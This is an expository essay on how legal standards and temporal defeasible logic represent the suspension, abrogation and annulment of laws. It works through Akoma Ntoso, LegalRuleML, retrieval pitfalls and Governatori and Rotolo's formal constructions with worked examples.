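Transaction time matters when a change is recorded late. In a sample document that Grandi and colleagues use, a decree changes a paragraph on cereal imports from 1 June 2000, but the system records the change only on 10 June. An official who looks up the paragraph on 5 June sees the old text and may make a wrong decision. The transaction time later shows that she acted in good faith, but not what the law was on 5 June, when the new text already applied. The standpoint that Governatori and colleagues describe follows the legal system, so it can differ from the transaction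 time when the database is updated late.

To remove a rule, the prototype cuts a period out of its validity and efficacy. Grandi and colleagues use the same operation for suspension and abrogation, and an earlier starting date would extend it to annulment. For a law in force since 2001, the periods would be:

| Removal | Period cut out |
|---|---|
| Suspension for one year | 2005 only |
| Abrogation | From 2005 onward |
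| Annulment | From 2001 onward |

This is compact, but it reduces each removal to a pair of dates. An abrogation retroactive to 2001 would cut out the same period as an annulment, although it may leave some of the law's past effects in place.

### Events and versions in Akoma Ntoso

Institutions that exchange laws need a common format. *Akoma Ntoso Version 1.0. Part 1* (2018), from the international standards body OASIS, describes one for parliamentary, legislative and judicial documents. Akoma Ntoso is a form of XML, which adds labels to a text so that software can process it.

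Suppose Act 12 replaces a section of Act 5 from 1 July. The file for Act 5 contains a "lifecycle", a list of dated events that each point to the document responsible, here Act 12. The old section has an end date linked to that event, and the new section has a start date. Separate labels mark when each section's efficacy starts and ends. The change is listed in the file for Act 12 under "active modifications", the changes it makes to other laws, and in the file for Act 5 under "passive modifications", the changes other laws make to it.

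Akoma Ntoso also has labels for the type of change. *Detecting Transitional Provisions in EU Legislation with Hybrid AI for Better Regulation* (Vagnoni and Palmirani, 2025) reproduces the lists for changes to force and efficacy, which include "unconstitutionality", "retroactivity", "inapplication" and "reEnactment", but neither "annulment" nor "suspension". An editor could use "inapplication" for a suspension. "Unconstitutionality" gives the reason for a removal but does not show whether it affects the past. A German ruling normally removes the rule from the beginning and an Austrian one only for the future, so the editor has to use dates to record the difference.

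The format assumes that every event that changes the law has a precise date and that a specific document causes it. Neither assumption fits the implied repeal of Wisconsin's 1849 abortion ban, which has several sources and no stated date, so an editor would have to choose one. OASIS acknowledges that such metadata is the editor's responsibility and may reflect one interpretation of the law.

### A suspended and annulled rule in LegalRuleML

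Akoma Ntoso describes documents, while a companion standard, OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021), describes the rules that lawyers find in them. It writes these rules in an if-then form that a reasoning program can use. The standard gives "repealed, annulled, suspended" as examples of a rule's validity, which can change over time. To record a change, an encoder combines a legal status, such as "in force", with a development, such as "starts", and attaches a time.

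Take the city's monthly hygiene fee of 100 euros, and suppose it began on 1 January. The council suspends it from 1 April to 30 June, and on 1 October a court annuls it from the beginning. The encoder might write:

```xml
<lrml:TemporalCharacteristics key="feeHistory">
  <lrml:TemporalCharacteristic key="e1">
    <lrml:forStatus iri="ex:Suspended"/>
    <lrml:hasStatusDevelopment iri="lrmlv:Starts"/>
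    <lrml:atTime keyref="#april1"/>
  </lrml:TemporalCharacteristic>
  <lrml:TemporalCharacteristic key="e2">
    <lrml:forStatus iri="ex:Suspended"/>
    <lrml:hasStatusDevelopment iri="ex:Ends"/>
    <lrml:atTime keyref="#july1"/>
  </lrml:TemporalCharacteristic>
  <lrml:TemporalCharacteristic key="e3">
    <lrml:forStatus iri="ex:Annulled"/>
    <lrml:hasStatusDevelopment iri="lrmlv:Starts"/>
    <lrml:atTime keyref="#october1"/>
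  </lrml:TemporalCharacteristic>
</lrml:TemporalCharacteristics>
```

The element names follow the standard, and the values beginning with "ex:" are placeholders. The encoder would define the three dates elsewhere in the file and link the block to the rule.

The last entry is difficult because it has room for only one date, and a retroactive annulment has two: 1 October, when the court ruled, and 1 January, when the fee lost its effect. If the encoder enters 1 October, a program that reads only the dates will calculate that a restaurant owes 600 euros for the six months outside the suspension. If she enters 1 January, the program will correctly calculate that the restaurant owes nothing, but the entry won't show when the court ruled. She could add a fourth entry for the missing date, but then every program that reads the file would have to be written to interpret the two dates together.

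### One event or two records?

Akoma Ntoso records the amendment of Act 5 twice, once in the file for the amending act and once in the file for Act 5. In *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms*, de Martim (2025) argues that this is a weakness because the amendment has no record of its own that both files can refer to. The Brazilian format LexML has the same problem. Its event identifiers are unique only within one file, so a program has to compare the source, target, type and date of two entries to guess whether they describe the same amendment.

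The European Legislation Identifier gives each law a stable web address, which can also specify a language and the version on a particular date. It can record that one law amends another, but it has no built-in way to describe the amendment as a separate event.

De Martim's proposed model stores each change once, as an event linked to everything involved. On 14 February 2000, for example, Brazil's Constitutional Amendment 26 added housing to the social rights in Article 6 of the constitution. A single event links the provision that ordered the change, the 1988 version it ended and the new version it created. Articles the amendment did not change keep their existing versions. An insertion only creates a version, and a repeal only ends one. The system calculates from these events when each version was valid, so nobody has to enter the period separately.

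Shared events would help when a court annuls an amending law, because a program could follow the links to every version that the law had created or ended. In the dog-licence example, it would find that rule B had ended rule A. It could not determine whether A comes back into force, since that depends on the country's law on revival. Suspension is also hard to represent in the model, because it neither creates a version nor ends one. The larger obstacle is that someone has to extract thousands of events from old statutes, and de Martim leaves the software for this to future work.

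### Why searching for similar text can return the wrong law

Many legal AI tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for passages that resemble the user's question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, a 2026 paper also by de Martim, argues that this method suits law badly because resemblance does not show whether a text was valid on a given date.

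Suppose a user asks whether Brazil's constitution contained a right to housing in 1999. It did not, because Amendment 26 added the right a year later. But the search may well return today's Article 6, which matches the question closely because it mentions housing. Including earlier versions in the collection does not solve the problem, because they share most of their wording with the current one, and a ranking by similarity has no sound basis for choosing the version in force in 1999.

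A filter that removes every version not in force on the chosen date would fix this example, so the argument applies only to similarity search used without a good database. But a filter that tracks only changes to the text can miss changes in how courts interpret it. Brazil's constitutional presumption of innocence has had the same wording since 1988. In 1991 the Supreme Court allowed imprisonment after a failed first appeal. It required a final judgment in 2009, reversed itself in 2016 and returned to the 2009 position in 2019. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* recommends recording such rulings as events too. The paper reports no tests of existing tools, so it explains how these errors arise but not how often they occur.

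### Extracting dates from EU legislation

A date filter is reliable only if the dates in the database are accurate, and those dates are hard to extract from many laws. As adopted, the EU's AI Act applied in general from August 2026, but some chapters applied from February or August 2025 and one set of obligations from August 2027. Lawyers call the clauses that set such dates transitional or final provisions.

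Vagnoni and Palmirani compared three ways of finding these provisions in a collection of 15,286 EU regulations and directives from 2010 to 2020. The first searched for fixed phrases such as "shall enter into force". The second used spaCy, a software library for analysing language, and the third used a language model. They checked the results against the EU's official metadata. Precision is the share of reported provisions that were correct, recall is the share of actual provisions that the method found, and the F1 score combines the two:

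| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Correct dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases | 69% | 70% | 0.70 | 46–49% |
| spaCy | 63% | 66% | 0.64 | 31% |
| Language model | 61% | 41% | 0.49 | 33–34% |

The ranges reflect slight differences between the figures in the paper's text and tables. Searching the whole collection for fixed phrases took about five minutes, while spaCy took three hours. The language model took four hours to process 5% of the documents.

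These results come from a small model with 14 billion parameters that saw only the last part of each law, so they do not show that language models are bad at this task today. The researchers judged that the model still handled retroactive provisions and multiple dates better than the other methods, but they give no separate scores for this. The fixed phrases did well partly because EU drafters follow a handbook with standard wording.

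The official metadata was also an imperfect benchmark. It lacked dates for some corrections to published laws, and about a hundred entries used placeholders such as the year 1001. One regulation was to enter into force the day after EU law ceased to apply to the United Kingdom, a condition that cannot be recorded in a field for a fixed date.

### What an entry marked "annulled" leaves out

Even complete and correct dates would not determine what an annulment does to a rule's effects. Suppose a legislature annuls the income rule that made a woman "needy". An editor can record the annulment in Akoma Ntoso or LegalRuleML, but neither standard computes that she loses that status and, as a result, her council house.

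LegalRuleML leaves this work to other software because OASIS designed it to be independent of any particular logic. Governatori and Palmirani, who chaired the committee behind it, had already worked on a logic for drawing conclusions along both time axes in the 2007 paper. To reach the right result, a reasoning program needs data on which effects depend on which rules and which effects the country's law protects. Even if a database correctly shows that Germany's levy on shop signs was void from the start, Anna still gets no refund because her assessment was final.

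## Why is deleting the rule not enough?

For example, a woman who earns 4,000 euros a year has a free council house because the old income limit for needy people was 5,000. Once the legislature removes that rule, a program that works out the effects of an annulment has to determine whether she loses the house and whether she gets the medical aid introduced in 2007.

After an annulment she gets neither the house nor the aid, while after a retroactive abrogation she may keep the house without getting the aid. Governatori and Rotolo note that in other cases all the past effects should survive. Deleting the rule from the program's list gives only the result that is right for annulment. In the first part of their 2008 study, they tried several other methods that didn't use dates, and each failed on some small example.

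### Facts, rules and defeaters

Governatori and Rotolo write legal rules in defeasible logic, which is designed for rules that normally hold but have exceptions. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a ranking that settles conflicts between rules. Olivieri, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Revising non-monotonic theories with sufficient and necessary conditions*, illustrate the three kinds of rule with everyday examples:

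- **A strict rule (→)** has no exceptions. All computer scientists are human.
- **A defeasible rule (⇒)** holds unless something defeats it. Computer scientists with an accepted paper travel to the conference.
- **A defeater (⤳)** can block a conclusion but cannot prove one. If there is a pandemic, travel might be prohibited, so we can no longer conclude that the scientist travels. We cannot conclude that she stays at home either.

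The woman's position in 2006 needs one fact and two defeasible rules:

```
Fact:  LowIncome
r1:    LowIncome ⇒ Needy
r2:    Needy ⇒ House
```

A conclusion is provable if it is a fact or follows from the facts by strict rules alone. Otherwise, it must meet three conditions:

1. Nobody can prove the opposite from facts and strict rules alone.
2. At least one strict or defeasible rule supports the conclusion, and everything that rule requires is provable.
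3. Every rule for the opposite either requires something that fails or ranks below an applicable strict or defeasible rule for the conclusion.

"Needy" is provable because r1 requires only a low income, which is a fact, and no rule supports the opposite conclusion. That makes r2 applicable, so "House" is provable too. Now suppose that the woman owns a flat, and that people who own a flat have no right to a council house. Two applicable rules now conflict. If neither ranks higher, no conclusion about the house follows. If r2 ranks higher, she has a right to it.

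Deleting a rule can therefore add a conclusion. If the two rules rank equally and the legislature repeals the one about flat owners, the woman gains a right she could not prove before. In classical logic, by contrast, removing a premise never makes anything new provable.

### Changing conclusions or changing rules

Belief revision is the study of how to change a body of beliefs when one must be removed or a new one conflicts with the rest. Its standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to Tamargo and colleagues, it grew out of earlier work by Alchourrón and Makinson on changes to legal codes. The relevant operation is contraction, which removes a statement from a theory and leaves a smaller theory from which that statement no longer follows.

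An AGM theory contains every statement that follows from it, so it does not distinguish between a rule that a parliament enacted and a conclusion drawn from that rule. Base revision keeps the two separate. It changes only the rules, which are its starting points here, and then derives the conclusions again.

Two codes can have the same conclusions and still be affected differently by the same change. Maranhão and colleagues show this with Brazil's law on the age of consent, and the income rules also illustrate it. Suppose one town has only r1 and r2, while another also has a rule that gives a house directly to anyone earning less than 5,000 euros. The same people get houses in both towns. If both towns then lower the threshold for neediness to 3,000 euros, the woman loses her house in the first town but keeps it in the second, a difference that cannot be predicted from the codes' conclusions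 alone.

### Removing the conclusion

Governatori and Rotolo first tried to model annulment by changing a theory's conclusions. In the woman's case, these are LowIncome, Needy and House. Their method deletes Needy and builds a new theory that yields the other two. The woman is no longer needy, but she keeps a house that she had only because she was needy.

This contraction satisfies all the AGM postulates, the formal conditions for a rational contraction. It still gives the wrong result for an annulment, which should also remove dependent effects. The result looks more like an abrogation, but the method would also preserve her medical aid if that rule were already in the theory.

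The obvious repair is to remove everything that follows from "Needy" as well. To find those effects, the method takes "Needy" as the only fact and applies the rules, which gives Needy and House. Subtracting both from the original list leaves only LowIncome, as an annulment should. But suppose the theory also contains the direct rule on housing:

```
Fact:  LowIncome
r1:    LowIncome ⇒ Needy
r2:    Needy ⇒ House
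r3:    LowIncome ⇒ House
```

The method subtracts the same two conclusions, so the woman loses the house again. That is wrong, because r3 gives her a right to it whether or not she is needy, and nobody has annulled r3.

Both methods also fail to separate the law from the facts of a single case, so a change in the evidence about one person can change the law for everyone. Governatori and Rotolo give the example of Nino, who pays the top rate of tax because he has a high income. If someone removes the statement that his income is high, the method builds a new theory from the one conclusion left, that the top rate applies. That conclusion becomes a rule without conditions, under which everyone pays the top rate whatever they earn.

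### Blocking the rule with a defeater

Governatori and Rotolo next left the facts and existing rules unchanged and added a defeater against "Needy". In its simplest form, the defeater blocks that conclusion whatever supports it, which is too strong. If another rule classes refugees as needy, annulling the income rule should not affect them, but the defeater would also stop them from being classed as needy.

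They therefore ranked the defeater above r1 but below every other rule that supports "Needy". This version handles both earlier examples correctly. With only r1 and r2, the woman loses her status and her house. If r3 is also present, she loses the status but keeps the house. If she is also a refugee, she stays needy, because the refugee rule outranks the defeater.

However, r1 is still part of the system, whereas an annulled rule should be gone. If a new legislature later removed the defeater, r1 would apply again without anyone re-enacting it. Italy's constitutional court rejected the idea that old rules stay dormant while newer ones are in force when it refused to revive the 1993 electoral rules.

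Another gap in the formal definition is that it adds the defeater only if "Needy" is provable at the time. If the program annuls r1 while handling the case of someone who earns 6,000 euros, nothing changes, and r1 still applies to the next person with a low income.

Governatori and Rotolo consider defeaters better suited to exceptions than to removals. Maranhão and colleagues similarly think this approach captures a rule's efficacy better than its validity, because it stops the rule's effects without removing the rule from the system. They also report an objection Alchourrón raised in the 1990s to defeasible logics in general. He thought that when a conclusion is withdrawn, someone has in fact revised the premises, and that a good model should make the revision explicit. On that view, the program should rewrite r1 to include its exception instead of keeping the old text and overruling it.

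### Deleting the rule and saving some of its effects

Deleting r1 avoids these problems and removes the rule itself, as annulment requires. "Needy" is then no longer provable, and neither is the conclusion about the house unless r3 supports it.

Deleting a rule removes too much when the aim is to abrogate it. The woman may have lived in the house since 2006, and an abrogation would normally let her stay. But the program recalculates her rights from the current rules, and the theory contains no record that she acquired the house while r1 was in force.

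One way to save the house is to give the old status a stand-in. Governatori and Rotolo block r1 with a defeater and add a new status, which can be written Needy′, together with a copy of each rule that depends on neediness:

```
r1:    LowIncome ⇒ Needy     (blocked)
r2:    Needy ⇒ House
new:   ⇒ Needy′
copy:  Needy′ ⇒ House
```

The woman is no longer needy, but Needy′ preserves her right to the house. They object that this method always removes the status, although some abrogations should preserve both the status and the right to the house.

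Another weakness of the method is that it copies only the rules about neediness that exist when the abrogation takes place. If the legislature passes the medical-aid rule before the abrogation, the program copies that rule too, and the woman gets the aid. If the legislature passes it a day after the abrogation, there is no copy and she does not. Her entitlement should not depend on which act came first.

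The most flexible method is to delete r1 and then add back whichever conclusions should survive. To keep only the house, the program adds the rule "⇒ House". To keep her status as well, it also adds "⇒ Needy", but then the medical-aid rule applies to her. A theory without dates can represent her as needy or not needy, but not as needy in 2006 and not needy in 2007.

The stand-in and the added conclusions have no conditions, so they also bring back the problem with Nino's tax. Under "⇒ House", a neighbour who earns 20,000 euros would have a right to a council house too.

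| Method | Is she needy? | Does she keep the house under r1 and r2? | Does she keep it if r3 also applies? | What happens to r1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract the conclusion | No | Yes | Yes | Replaced, like all the other rules |
| Remove all consequences | No | No | No | Replaced, like all the other rules |
| Add a ranked defeater | No | No | Yes | Stays, but blocked |
| Delete the rule | No | No | Yes | Gone |
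| Add a stand-in | No | Yes | Yes | Stays, but blocked |
| Delete the rule and add back the house | No | Yes | Yes | Gone |

An annulment should remove the rule and give "No, No, Yes", which only deletion does. An abrogation has no single correct row, because the law determines which effects survive.

### Why rewinding does not work

Even deletion runs into trouble when the change is retroactive. A program could try to rewind the law to the date from which the removal takes effect, delete the rule there and then replay all the later changes. This works if the rule was already in the system on that date. Governatori and Rotolo describe a sequence in which it was not. With dates added, it runs as follows:

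- In 2006 the theory contains only the fact that the woman has a low income.
- In 2007 the legislature adds r1 and r2 with effect from 2006.
- In 2008 it removes r1, also with effect from 2006.

When the program rewinds to 2006, there is no r1 to delete, because it had not been enacted yet. The program then replays the 2007 change, which adds r1 to the system, so the removal has no effect and the woman still counts as needy.

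The difficulty is that there are now several versions of 2006. As people saw it in 2006, the year had neither rule. As they saw it in 2007, it had both, and from 2008 onward it has only r2. The removal has to start from the version of 2007:

```
2006 as seen in 2008  =  (2006 as seen in 2007) without r1
```

Legislative databases need two time axes for the same reason. Governatori and Rotolo concluded that each version of a legal system, which they call a repository, must have its own complete timeline, including its own account of the past. Their temporal logic specifies which rules and conclusions persist from one repository to the next.

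### A partial correction

In a 2010 journal article, Governatori and Rotolo repeated that neither belief revision nor base revision could model annulment and abrogation properly. Rotolo soon softened this view in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic* (2010), which argues that base revision can capture "some significant aspects" of annulments, abrogations and derogations, but only "under some restrictions". The abstract does not specify these restrictions. Because the claim covers only some aspects of these changes, it does not amount to a full alternative to a model with two timelines.

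In *Legal contractions* (2013), Governatori, Rotolo and colleagues later treated contraction in law as a family of operations rather than a single one, including removing rules, adding exceptions and changing the ranking of rules. They add that removing a legal effect sometimes means acting on the intermediate conclusions that lead to it. To end the woman's right to the house, for example, a legislature could leave the housing rule alone and remove her status as needy.

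Someone also has to decide which rule to remove when several would do. Maranhão and colleagues give an example with two rules: Brasília is the capital of Brazil, and the federal administration must be in the capital. Suppose a new law requires the administration to be in Rio de Janeiro. The old conclusion that it must be in Brasília has to be removed. Removing either rule would do this, but logic alone does not determine which one the legislature meant to give up.

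Removing as few rules as possible does not settle that choice, and the smallest set can be hard to compute. Olivieri and colleagues describe a murder trial in which three rules support a finding of guilt and three oppose it. Under one ranking, the rule about the defendant's gun is indispensable to the finding, so removing it is enough to block the finding. Under another, any two of the three supporting rules are enough to establish guilt, so the defence has to remove two. Checking whether a single rule is indispensable is fairly quick, but finding the smallest set to remove is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. If the authority names the rule it is annulling, the program does not have to search for that set.

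## How does temporal defeasible logic tell annulment from abrogation?

Temporal defeasible logic adds dates to the facts, rules and defeaters of defeasible logic. A program can then treat a woman as needy in 2006 but not in 2007, which none of the methods for deleting or blocking an undated rule could do. The logic distinguishes abrogation from annulment by whether conclusions that already followed from the removed rule carry over into later repositories, or versions of the legal system. They carry over after an abrogation but not after an annulment.

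*Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, by Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues, covered annulment in 2005 but had no separate operation for abrogation. In 2007, Governatori and colleagues added abrogation and proposed that an annulment should stop conclusions from persisting across repositories, but they gave no mechanism for this. Governatori and Rotolo supplied one in 2008, in the second part of *Changing Legal Systems*, and published the full version in a journal in 2010.

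### How to read a dated rule

Suppose that in 2007 the legislature enacts the old income rule with effect from 2006. In the logic, the rule looks like this:

```
(r1: LowIncome^2006 ⇒ Needy^(2006,pers))^(2006,pers) @ (2007,pers)
```

From the inside out, it has four parts:

- **LowIncome^2006** is a literal (a statement or its negation) with a date. The woman has a low income in 2006.
- **Needy^(2006,pers)** is the conclusion. The mark "pers", for persistent, means that she becomes needy in 2006 and stays so until something ends it. With the mark "tran", for transient, she would be needy in 2006 only.
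- **^(2006,pers)** after the bracket is the time of force, when the program can use the rule. It starts in 2006 and has no end.
- **@ (2007,pers)** is the repository. The rule enters the legal system in 2007, and later versions inherit it. With "tran", it would belong to the 2007 version alone.

An authority can remove a rule before it comes into force. Governatori and colleagues describe a rule issued in 2007 that stops people from retiring at 60 from 2009 onward. A new government can remove the rule in 2008 because it is already in the repository.

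### Queries with two dates

Every query fixes a repository time and a derivation time. The expression

```
+∂ 2006@2008  Needy^2006
```

means that the program can prove, from the 2008 repository and the rules in force in 2006, that the woman was needy in 2006. With a minus sign, it means that the program can show that no such proof exists. To answer the query, the program:

1. collects everything in the 2008 repository, including what it inherits from earlier ones;
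2. keeps only the rules in force in 2006;
3. tries to prove the conclusion from them, checking rules for the opposite as in ordinary defeasible logic.

The date of the query can change the answer. In an example from Governatori and Rotolo, an employee's taxable income passes 100,000 dollars on 4 January. A rule in force since 1 January sets a top rate of 50% for anyone above that threshold at the end of the month. On 15 February the legislature lowers the rate to 30%. The program applies 50% if she files her return on 20 January and 30% if she files after 15 February.

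Even the ranking of rules can vary with both dates. Under Queensland's water restrictions of 2007, people in odd-numbered houses could water their gardens on Tuesdays but not on Mondays. The permission therefore ranked above the general ban on Tuesdays and below it on Mondays.

Using two dates also solves the rewinding problem. If the legislature removes r1 in 2008 with effect from 2006, the program adds an entry for 2006 to the 2008 repository and leaves the 2007 repository unchanged.

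### Rules that change other rules

A meta-rule is a rule whose conclusion is itself a rule. It can represent anything that changes the law, including a repeal or a court's annulment, and it can have conditions. For example, an Italian emergency decree loses its effect from the beginning if parliament does not convert it into law within sixty days. For a decree issued on day 1, an encoder could write:

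```
(m: NotConverted^60 ⇒ (decree: ∅)^(1,pers)) @ (1,pers)
```

The sign ∅ means there is no rule. So if day 60 passes without a conversion, the decree has no content from day 1 onward. The meta-rule has a repository but no time of force, because it applies at every date within the version it belongs to.

Before the program can use a rule, it must derive the rule's current content. Each label, such as r1, works as a function that returns only one version of this content for a given date and repository. So if one meta-rule annuls r1 and another amends it for the same date and repository, the two conflict, and the ranking must settle which prevails. Some rules, such as the unamendable parts of a constitution, have the same content in every repository.

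In 2005 Governatori and colleagues pointed out that a transient meta-rule could also represent a "temporary annulment", which would work much like a suspension.

### Void rules and empty rules

An abrogation makes a rule void (⊥), so the rule still exists but nothing new follows from it. An annulment makes the rule empty (∅), so there is no rule for the dates the annulment covers. Tamargo and colleagues explain the difference in terms of functions, where a void rule has a value with no conditions or conclusion, and an empty rule has no value.

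Let T = (F, R, ≺) be a theory with facts F, rules R and a ranking ≺. To remove rule r from date ta onward in repository t′, the program adds one meta-rule:

```
Abrogation:  (F, R ∪ {(abr: ⇒ (r: ⊥)^(ta,pers)) @ (t′,pers)}, ≺)
Annulment:   (F, R ∪ {(mr:  ⇒ (r: ∅)^(ta,pers)) @ (t′,pers)}, ≺)
```

If r is not provable in T, neither operation changes anything. The second formula is the simple form of annulment. It is for a variant of the logic in which conclusions do not persist across repositories.

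Where they do persist, the program can carry a conclusion over from an earlier repository if it meets four conditions:

1. The rule behind the conclusion was provable in the earlier repository.
2. Everything that the rule requires was provable there too.
3. The rule is not empty in the current repository.
4. No applicable rule for the opposite has blocked the conclusion in the earlier repository, the current one or any in between.

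The third condition, that the rule is not empty, distinguishes abrogation from annulment. An abrogated rule is void but not empty, so conclusions that followed from it before its abrogation can carry over. Annulment blocks this carry-over because it leaves the rule empty.

Keeping an abrogated rule in the system also lets courts still apply it to earlier events, because a rule that is void only from 2012 keeps its old content for 2011.

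If an abrogation takes effect from the rule's first day, the rule is void from the start, but its earlier conclusions still carry over. Cristani, Olivieri and Rotolo (2017), in *Changes to Temporary Norms*, observe that this case is hard to distinguish from annulment. They mention the name "ghost norms" for rules that have no period of validity left but may still have effects.

### A prime minister and a time limit

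Italy's Act 124 of July 2008 suspended criminal proceedings against the prime minister and three other senior office-holders during their time in office. Under the Italian penal code, the time limit for prosecuting a crime stops running during such a suspension. Tamargo and colleagues imagine a prime minister accused of taking bribes at the beginning of 2006, and compare two ways of removing the act on 1 January 2011:

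- **Abrogation.** The clock stopped in July 2008 and starts again in 2011. Two and a half years have passed.
- **Annulment.** Seen from 2011, the clock never stopped. Five years have passed.

Annulling a law that protected the prime minister from trial brings him closer to escaping trial altogether, because the time limit may run out sooner.

In the formal version, with dates simplified to whole years, the abrogation makes the act void from 2011 and the annulment makes it empty from 2008. Part of the difference comes from the dates, not the choice between void and empty. The effect of that choice can be isolated only if both removals start on the same date.

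### How an annulment reaches dependent effects

Making a rule empty removes only its direct effects, a problem Governatori and colleagues noticed in 2007. Suppose one rule leads from a to b and another from b to c, and an authority later annuls the first. The program can stop b from carrying over, but c followed from the second rule, which is unchanged. All four conditions for carrying c over are met, so c still carries over.

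The solution of Governatori and Rotolo begins with a list of everything that might depend on the annulled rule's conclusion. For a conclusion b, the dependence set is:

```
Dep(b) = {b} ∪ {c : some rule concludes c and has a condition in Dep(b)}
```

The program starts with b, adds the conclusion of every rule that requires b, then adds the conclusion of every rule that requires one of those conclusions, and continues until there are no new conclusions to add. If b is persistent from time 10, a rule that requires b at time 15 depends on it, but if b is transient, only a rule that requires b at time 10 does.

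The set contains everything that could depend on b, including conclusions that also have another basis. To decide which of them fall, the program creates an auxiliary literal for each, such as ann(b), meaning "b is annulled". It then adds new rules that pass this status down the chain:

- For the annulled rule, one new rule concludes ann(b) without conditions, and a defeater blocks b.
- For each rule that requires something in the set, a copy replaces the dependent conditions with their "annulled" versions and concludes that the result is annulled too. A defeater then blocks the result if its annulled status is provable.
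- For each rule that reaches something in the set without relying on the set, a new rule concludes that the result is *not* annulled. It outranks the copies.

### The worked example

Governatori and Rotolo apply this to a theory with three facts and four rules:

```
Facts:  a^10,  c^10,  f^10

r1:  a^10        ⇒  b^(10,pers)
r2:  b^10, c^10  ⇒  d^(10,pers)
r3:  d^10        ⇒  e^(10,pers)
r4:  f^10        ⇒  e^(10,tran)
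```

All the facts and rules belong to repository 1 and persist into later ones, and all the rules are in force from time 10. The letters have no meaning in the original, but they could describe a woman's rights in year 10:

| Letter | Possible meaning |
|---|---|
| a | She has a low income |
| b | She is needy |
| c | She is registered as living in the town |
| d | She has a right to a council house |
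| e | She has a right to a bus pass |
| f | She is a student |

In repository 1, everything is provable. Her low income makes her needy, and because she also lives in the town, she has a right to a council house. She qualifies for the bus pass under both r3, which gives one to people with a right to a council house, and r4, which gives one to students for the year.

In repository 2, an authority removes r1 with effect from time 10.

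**Abrogation** makes rule r1 void. The program can no longer use r1 to derive b afresh, but b carries over because it was provable in repository 1 and r1 is not empty. Rule r2 again yields d from b and c, and r3 then yields e from d. Rule r4 also supports e. She keeps her status, the house and the bus pass.

**Annulment.** The dependence set of b is {b, d, e}, and the program adds eight entries. With the misprints corrected and the repeated dates left out, they are:

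```
r1:       ∅
r1~:               ⤳  ¬b
r1_ann:            ⇒  ann(b)
r2_rep:   c, ann(b) ⇒  ann(d)
r2_ann:   ann(d)    ⤳  ¬d
r3_rep:   ann(d)    ⇒  ann(e)
r3_ann:   ann(e)    ⤳  ¬e
r4_nan:   f         ⇒  ¬ann(e)
```

The program then works down the chain:

1. **b falls.** Rule r1 is empty, so b cannot carry over, and no other rule supports it. The entry r1_ann proves ann(b).
2. **d falls.** Rule r2 is intact, and d would otherwise carry over from repository 1. But c and ann(b) are both provable, so r2_rep proves ann(d). The defeater r2_ann then blocks d.
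3. **e survives.** From ann(d), r3_rep supports ann(e). But she is a student, so r4_nan supports the opposite and outranks r3_rep. Since ann(e) is not provable, the defeater r3_ann does not apply, and r4 still yields e.

| Provable at time 10? | Repository 1 | Repository 2, after abrogation | Repository 2, after annulment |
|---|---|---|---|
| b (needy) | Yes | Yes | No |
| d (council house) | Yes | Yes | No |
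| e (bus pass) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a student |

Apart from the empty version of r1, the new entries belong only to repository 2. They do not have to persist, because a conclusion from repository 1 can reach repository 3 only if nothing blocks it in repository 2. Since they do not persist, the legislature can still give her a house under a new rule in repository 3.

### What happens to the bus pass in year 11?

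Governatori and Rotolo follow e only at time 10. At time 11, the definition appears to give the wrong answer. As a student, the woman has a pass for year 10 only, whereas r3 gave her a lasting one. Once r4_nan has defeated ann(e), nothing blocks e, so the lasting pass from r3 also carries over from repository 1. She would still have a pass in year 11, although its only remaining basis covered year 10. This happens because ann(e) applies to the conclusion as a whole and not to each separate ground for it.

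The same paper may contain a simpler solution. Its formal definition requires a rule's conditions to be provable in the earlier repository, but its explanation in words requires them to be provable in the current one. Under this stricter test, d would fall as soon as b did, without any auxiliary literals. Rule r3 would then not apply, and the bus pass would end after year 10. After an abrogation, b, d and e would still carry over. The stricter test therefore gives the right results in this example with far fewer rules, although one example does not show that it would work for every legal change.

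### Misprints in the 2008 definitions

Several slips in the 2008 text could mislead anyone who tries to implement it:

| What the text has | What it should have | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The closing explanation has annulment set the rule to ⊥ | ∅ | With ⊥, b would carry over as after an abrogation |
| The defeater r1~ points to b | ¬b | A defeater for b cannot block b |
| The program can "prove ann(e)" | ¬ann(e) | If ann(e) were provable, e would fall |
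| Rule r4_nan later appears as r4_ann | r4_nan | The two names stand for different kinds of rule |
| The general defeater for a dependent rule s blocks the conclusion of r, the annulled rule | The conclusion of s | Otherwise d and e would never be blocked |
| The general ranking compares "nan" rules with "ann" rules | "nan" with "rep" | Only "nan" and "rep" rules have opposite conclusions |
| In the test for persistent literals, t′ ≤ t′ | t′ ≤ t | The printed condition is always true |

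The definition of the dependence set also mixes up two rules, r and s, where it needs only one. The minus sign before ∂ is explained as the absence of a "definite" proof, but it should mean the absence of a defeasible proof.

Later papers that restate the 2010 system confirm some of these corrections. Tamargo and colleagues use ∅ for annulment and put the negation in the defeater. Cristani and colleagues reprint the whole construction, including the confusion between r and s. They change t′ ≤ t′ to t ≤ t′, which reverses the correct order, since a conclusion that holds from time 10 can support a rule at time 15 but not at time 5. They also print the defeaters as ordinary rules. Those rules would let the program prove that the woman is not needy, when it should only fail to prove that she is.

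The sign ⊥ can also cause confusion. It stands for the "empty rule" in the 2005 and 2007 papers, and the 2007 paper uses it for both kinds of removal.

### Which effects survive an abrogation?

*A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (2010), a paper on software agents that change their own rules while running, describes this approach as having operations that preserve "all or some" of a removed rule's effects. However, the 2008 definition of abrogation provides no way to choose which effects to keep. If conclusions persist across repositories, every conclusion carries over unless another rule blocks it.

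This matters for the woman who should perhaps keep her council house but not qualify for the medical aid introduced in 2007. If the income rule made her persistently needy, she is still needy in 2007 after an abrogation, and she gets the aid. If the encoder marks her status as transient and her right to the house as persistent, she was needy only in 2006, so she keeps the house but does not get the aid. The logic can therefore represent a result that could not be represented without dates, but the encoder must choose the marks when writing the rules, perhaps years before anyone considers repealing them.

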